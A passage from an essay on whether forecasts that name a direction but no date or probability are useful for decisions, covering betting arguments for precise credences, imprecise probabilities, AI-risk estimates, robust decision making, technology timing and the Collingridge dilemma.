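Jotto999 is right about what counts as a record. The review of the 2008 debate gives an example. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that the brain has no special region for designing cars, and that this hinted that simple designs could learn many different things. The reviewer searched the debate for this argument and couldn't find it, though Yudkowsky had made a related claim that human-level AI could learn many jobs. He may have made the argument elsewhere, but nobody can score a forecast without the original words.

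Yudkowsky's defenders are right that readers can judge an argument, such as the one that faster engineers would speed up progress, without knowing how many of his other predictions came true. His record matters when he asks people to trust his judgement on something they can't check, such as whether the support for a conclusion really is lopsided.

By then Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed to one properly worded bet. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Yudkowsky won, scoring one bit better because he had given the outcome twice Christiano's probability. Christiano had expected the result to be "mostly noise" and had wanted more bets on more important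 questions, but they couldn't agree on any.

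## Acting on a direction without a date

A forecaster can decline to name a year or a probability, but the people who rely on him still have to decide what to do. According to one school of thought, they can't avoid probabilities, because every choice implies one. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose *Truth and probability* (1931) proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by their willingness to act or bet on it.

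*The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives the example of a traveller who can pay $10 for insurance that would refund a $500 air fare. If she thinks she has a 1% chance of using it, the insurance is worth $5 to her, so she shouldn't buy it. Conversely, if she cares only about the average cost and turns the insurance down, she is acting as if the chance is below 2%, because 2% of $500 is $10.

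However, she would make the same choice at 0.1% as at 1.9%. A single choice implies only an upper or lower limit on a probability. To find an exact figure, we would have to offer her many bets at different prices, and she would need a definite price at which she changes her mind.

A common argument for having exact probabilities uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 60% chance. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so he spends $1.20 to get back $1. Ramsey argued that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability is open to such a loss. But a person who refuses to name prices never buys the tickets. In *The Credence Assumption*, the blogger vmasrani disputes the claim that people who assign no probabilities are vulnerable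 to Dutch books.

### Two bets on the weather

*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an example in which refusing to bet also has a cost. The paper begins with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems arbitrary to put the chance that the next object is toothpaste at 18%, 54% or 91%. Many philosophers conclude that a reasonable person would have an imprecise probability, meaning a range such as 10% to 80%.

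Elga then offers this person two bets in a row. She knows both are coming, and her opinion doesn't change between them. If the bets are about rain tomorrow, they pay as follows.

| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against rain | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet on rain | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | Nothing | Nothing |

If she gives rain a precise probability p, she expects to gain 15 − 25p dollars from the bet against rain, which is positive when p is below 60%. She expects to gain 25p − 10 dollars from the bet on rain, which is positive when p is above 40%. At least one of these gains is positive whatever p is, so she never refuses both bets.

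If her probability is anything from 10% to 80%, neither bet is clearly good or bad, and it seems reasonable for her to refuse either. But then she may refuse both and end up with nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

Elga considers several ways to defend imprecise probabilities. The bettor could act as if her probability of rain were 45%, the middle of the range, but then she would pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. If her evidence is too weak to support an exact probability, it is also too weak to support an exact price. She could become more confident of rain after refusing to bet against it, but her refusal is not evidence about the weather. Or she could plan to accept the bet on rain if she refuses the bet against it. Elga objects that the bet on rain pays the same whether or not she has refused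 the other bet, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

James Joyce, one of the philosophers Elga criticises, argued in 2005 that thin evidence leaves many probabilities open, and that a person's beliefs should reflect this range. Joyce later compared such a person to a committee whose members each have a precise probability. If every member prefers the same option, the person should choose it. Every member prefers taking both of Elga's bets to taking neither, so the committee would never refuse both if it voted on them together, but it could if it voted on each bet separately.

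In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend a rule for choosing between options: judge each one by the probability in your range that makes it look worst, then pick the option that does best. Suppose a person follows this rule and also looks ahead. If she has already bet against rain, adding the bet on rain gives her a certain $5, so she will add it. If she has refused to bet against rain, she will refuse the bet on rain too, because she would expect to lose $7.50 if the chance of rain were 10%. At the start she is therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, and she takes the $5. The rule avoids Elga's bad result, but it makes her very cautious, since she would turn down either bet if someone offered it alone.

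*Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that Elga's argument also fails if imprecise probabilities are vague in the way a word like "tall" is, with no exact boundary.

These replies make it doubtful that everyone must have an exact probability for everything. Elga also allows that two perfectly rational people might give different probabilities on the same evidence. So even if he is right, a forecaster may need a number for his own decisions and still have no reason to think that anyone else should use it.

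### Numbers for things nobody knows

In 1937 John Maynard Keynes wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about some questions, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead and when a new invention would become obsolete. He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, defended a similar view in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, President Obama's advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was there. Kay and King thought these figures hid the fact that nobody knew. They recommend asking "What is going on here?" and choosing plans that can survive surprises.

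The 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba shows the danger of leaving numbers out of a forecast. American military chiefs privately thought the invasion had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* before testing whether forecasts lose information when they use words instead of numbers.

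They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament about world politics. They sorted the probabilities into a few equal categories, replaced each probability with the midpoint of its category, and scored the forecasts again. With two categories, for example, everything above 50% became 75%, much as if the forecaster had said only "likely". They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities.

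| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | 2% | 40% |

The superforecasters' increases are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If someone gives a 97% probability to events that happen 97% of the time, the average squared error is about 0.03. Rounding the 97% to 75% raises the error to nearly 0.08.

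This is good evidence against the claim that probabilities for complicated, one-off events are meaningless. The result held for both shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but the forecasters made their predictions an average of only 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that the data can't show what happens over several years. People in a tournament also learn from frequent results, which someone forecasting thirty years ahead can't do. For untrained people who worked alone, rounding to seven categories increased the error by only 0.5%, and fine distinctions probably matter even less on questions where nobody has yet shown any skill.

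The study also rounded only the probabilities, and every question had a specific event and a deadline. The result therefore supports replacing "likely" with "80%", but it is not evidence that a forecaster who knows only the direction of a change should give a year.

### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Short-range political forecasts have a record that anyone can check. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI have no such record. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For extinction from AI, there are no similar past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to guess.

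The guesses differ widely. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that counting deaths from AI so far wouldn't help. The count would probably imply a very low risk, but only from today's AI, and people are worried about future AI.

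A good record on other questions doesn't show whose guess to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does too but never gives a probability below 1%. The second may overestimate the probability of rare disasters ten-thousandfold, but they calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that he scores worse.

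Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore these probabilities and adopt policies that help across a range of estimates, including when the risk is negligible. In particular, they think governments should not restrict AI development, because restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies must work when the risk is negligible but not when it is high.

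The objection is fair, because rejecting a policy also implies that the probability is below some limit. Suppose a restriction costs 1 and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 10,000. Rejecting the restriction on cost makes sense only if that risk is below 0.1%. Separately from such sums, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should be able to justify any limit on people's freedom with reasons those people can examine. This principle puts the burden of proof on the government, and someone could accept it while believing that the risk is high.

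In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping the probability but also asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against. He gives the example of a die with a star on one side, blanks on two, and three sides that no one has seen. The evidence supports 1/6 for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference between the two represents ignorance about the unseen sides.

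Two experts can both give a 25% probability of catastrophe for different reasons. One might put 25% on the evidence for it, 75% on the evidence against it and nothing on ignorance. The other might put 0.1% on the evidence for it, 0.3% on the evidence against it and 99.6% on ignorance. A policymaker would want to know which expert she is listening to. If it is the second, she still has to decide what to do about a catastrophe with a Belief of 0.1% (the evidence for it) and a Plausibility of 99.7% (that evidence plus ignorance). Lohn admits that these figures are also guesses, and that different ways of combining experts' answers can give different and sometimes paradoxical results.

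### When 10% and 90% call for the same act

Even a very wide range of probabilities is enough for some decisions. Suppose a hospital can buy a backup generator that costs 1 and would save 20 in a long blackout. If the chance of such a blackout during the generator's life is p, the generator saves 20p on average, so it is worth buying whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%. The hospital gains 1 on average if the chance is 10% and 17 if it is 90%, so engineers who disagree about which is right can still agree to buy the generator.

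In this case the hospital doesn't need to settle the dispute about imprecise probabilities. It only has to know that the chance is above 5%, and it is often easy to establish that a chance is above such a low threshold. If the hospital's range is 10% to 90%, every member of Joyce's committee votes to buy.

The probability of an outage matters again when the hospital decides how much to prepare. Suppose a larger generator costs another 5 and saves a further 10 if there is an outage. The extra spending is worthwhile only if the chance of an outage is above 50%, so the engineers' disagreement about that chance can now affect the decision.

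The date also matters if the hospital has to keep paying. A 90% chance of a blackout without a date can justify a single payment for a generator that lasts, but not necessarily an annual bill. Suppose the hospital rents the generator for 1 a year. Renting is worthwhile only if the chance of a blackout that year exceeds 5%. If there is a 90% chance of a blackout at some point in the next hundred years, and every year is equally likely, the chance in any one year is only 0.9%. Renting then saves 0.18 a year on average but costs 1.

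### Plans for many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method, now known as robust decision making, for choosing a plan without first agreeing on a forecast. They described it for the RAND Corporation in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts and decision-makers start by listing the available plans, the things they don't know and what would count as success. They then use a computer model to test every plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. If a promising plan fails under some combinations, they look for the conditions those combinations share, change the plan to protect against them, and test it again. Finally, the analysts show the decision-makers each plan's trade-offs.

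Many comparisons use regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a power company, like American ones in 1972, doesn't know whether demand will grow slowly or quickly. The table gives made-up costs for three plans, including the cost of any shortages.

| Plan | Cost if demand grows slowly | Cost if it grows quickly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
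| Build ten plants now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Build none | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Build two, and more if demand grows | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Building two plants is never the cheapest choice in hindsight, but it is always close. It also has the lowest average cost if the chance of fast growth is between 33% and 78%. The company can choose this option without a good forecast, provided it can build more plants in time.

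Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied the method to economic growth and pollution over the coming century. Policies that fixed the pace of environmental improvement in advance, from doing nothing extra to a crash programme, each did badly in some futures. They then tried setting a target for pollution and adjusting the effort to meet it. This worked better, except where meeting the target was extremely expensive. So they added a safety valve that relaxed the target if costs rose above a limit. The revised policy did reasonably well across a much wider range of futures.

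The method still depends on probability, since someone has to choose which futures to test. Suppose the power company adds a future in which demand grows so fast that building in stages costs 30, while ten plants still cost 10. If it wants to keep its largest regret small, it should now build all ten. To leave that future out, the company has to judge it too unlikely to matter, which is a rough estimate of probability. Lempert and his colleagues handle this by showing decision-makers the conditions in which a plan fails and letting them judge whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. That is usually easier than predicting how fast demand will grow.

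### When the date is everything

Now suppose that a firm is certain home robots will become practical, but thinks this is equally likely to happen in any of the next 20 years. The firm has enough money to last 3 years. Its chance of still being in business when the robots arrive is

3 / 20 = 15%

Suppose a firm has a 15% chance of getting the timing right. If it does, it gets back five times what it spent, and otherwise it gets back nothing. Its average return is 0.15 × 5, or 75 cents for each dollar, so it should not start now even if it is right about the direction.

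Learning the date would help the firm much more than becoming more confident about the direction. If the firm learned that the robots would arrive within ten years, its chance would double to 30%, and it would get back $1.50 for each dollar. It could instead wait ten years and start then if robots still weren't practical, which would also give it a 30% chance. But there is an even chance that the robots would arrive while it waited and another firm would take the market.

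People who are choosing a career have a similar problem, which is why Kokotajlo wanted a distribution over the dates for advanced AI.

### The Media Lab

*Timing Technology*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a group of people in the robot firm's position. In 1987 Stewart Brand published a book about the Media Lab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and what its members expected computers to do. Gwern read it three decades later and found the predictions remarkably accurate. Much of what the book described had become ordinary, including fast internet connections and pocket computers. But few of the people in it had become rich from being right. They had usually started a few years too early or too late, and someone the book never mentioned had made the money.

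The company General Magic imagined small networked touchscreen devices around 1990, but Apple and Google won most of the smartphone market nearly two decades later. One investor expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was disappointed "over and over again" before they did. Virtual reality, which people foresaw in the 1950s, took even longer. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, says large projects to sell it failed because screens, sensors and batteries cost too much.

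Investors can't easily avoid the problem by backing every company. Gwern points out that of the 272 American car companies in 1909, three came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt. Someone who knew in 2000 that a social network would make its founder a billionaire by 2010 couldn't have bought shares in "social networks". Facebook didn't exist yet, and most of its early growth happened before the public could invest.

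Gwern sounds more confident than his evidence justifies. He didn't grade the book's predictions individually, and he chose a famous laboratory after seeing how things turned out. He also argues that entrepreneurs keep trying every good idea, so there are no overlooked opportunities to find. But he quotes Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus, as saying that someone could have built its headset in 2007, and that nobody was paying attention. If Luckey was right, some good opportunities go unused for years.

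The forecasts were also more useful to individuals than Gwern claims. A person who learned to program in 1987 because computers would be everywhere didn't need to know when smartphones would arrive, because they could earn a salary from programming every year until then. A forecast without a date is most useful to people who can wait, or whose investment earns a return in the meantime.

Gwern thinks society can wait in this way even when its members can't. Suppose seven robot firms start one after another, each with money for three years, so that together they cover all 20 years. They spend 7 and the successful one earns 5, so together they lose 2. But firms keep only a small part of the value they create. If the robots are worth 50 in total to their users, society gains far more than the firms lose. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about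 2% of the value of their innovations, which would make society's gain even larger.

Gwern compares good research funding to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. A funder who uses it picks each option with a probability equal to the chance she gives it of being the best. If she gives three fields of research a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being the most promising, she funds them with about six, three and one of her next ten grants. After a failure she lowers a field's share, but not to zero, because the parts it lacks may become cheap enough later. A directional forecast, such as that virtual reality will almost certainly work some day, gives her a reason to keep trying after ten failures, though less often.

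Failed attempts can also show what is missing. Gwern suggests that Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, should have aimed to demonstrate that a programmable machine was possible but limited by slow, bulky mechanical parts, so that people would know what to improve.

### Direction and profit

Traders seem to be an exception, because they can make money from a direction alone. Leitch and Tanner wanted to explain why firms pay for professional forecasts that are often no closer to the outcome than those from a simple rule. They compared interest rate forecasts with what a trader would have earned by following them, and found that profits depended more on getting the direction right than on keeping errors small.

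Suppose a trader always bets the same amount, and interest rates rise from 6% to 6.5%. The trader makes money with a forecast of 9%, because it predicted a rise, and loses money with a forecast of 5.9%, even though that forecast was much closer.

The size of the change would matter to a trader who bet more when he expected a larger move, or who had to cover trading costs. These forecasts also had dates, since each was for a particular period a few months ahead. A trader who knows only that rates will rise eventually is in the same position as the robot firm, because he may run out of money before they do. Leitch and Tanner's result is therefore evidence that a forecast can be valuable without a size, but not that it can be valuable without a date.

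### Acting early

Governments often have to decide about a technology before they know how large its effects will be or when they will come. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

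His example was the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. It didn't foresee smog or suburbs that people could hardly leave without driving. By the time these effects became obvious, whole cities depended on cars.

If correcting a technology costs 1 early and 20 late, the decision resembles the hospital's, and an early correction is worth making if the chance of serious harm is above 5%. This assumes that the government knows what to correct. If it has only a one in four chance of picking the right problem, the early correction saves 5 on average when harm occurs, and the threshold rises to 20%. A forecast in 1906 that cars would change society enormously would have been correct, but the commission couldn't have learned from it to worry about exhaust instead of dust.

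Collingridge therefore recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. A government can build many small power stations instead of one enormous one, and keep alternatives in use so that it can switch if something goes wrong. It needs to notice harm quickly and be willing to change course, but it doesn't need to know in advance when the harm will appear. Small stations may produce more expensive electricity for decades, but the flexibility is worth the cost when the government expects large effects and can't yet tell which ones will be harmful.
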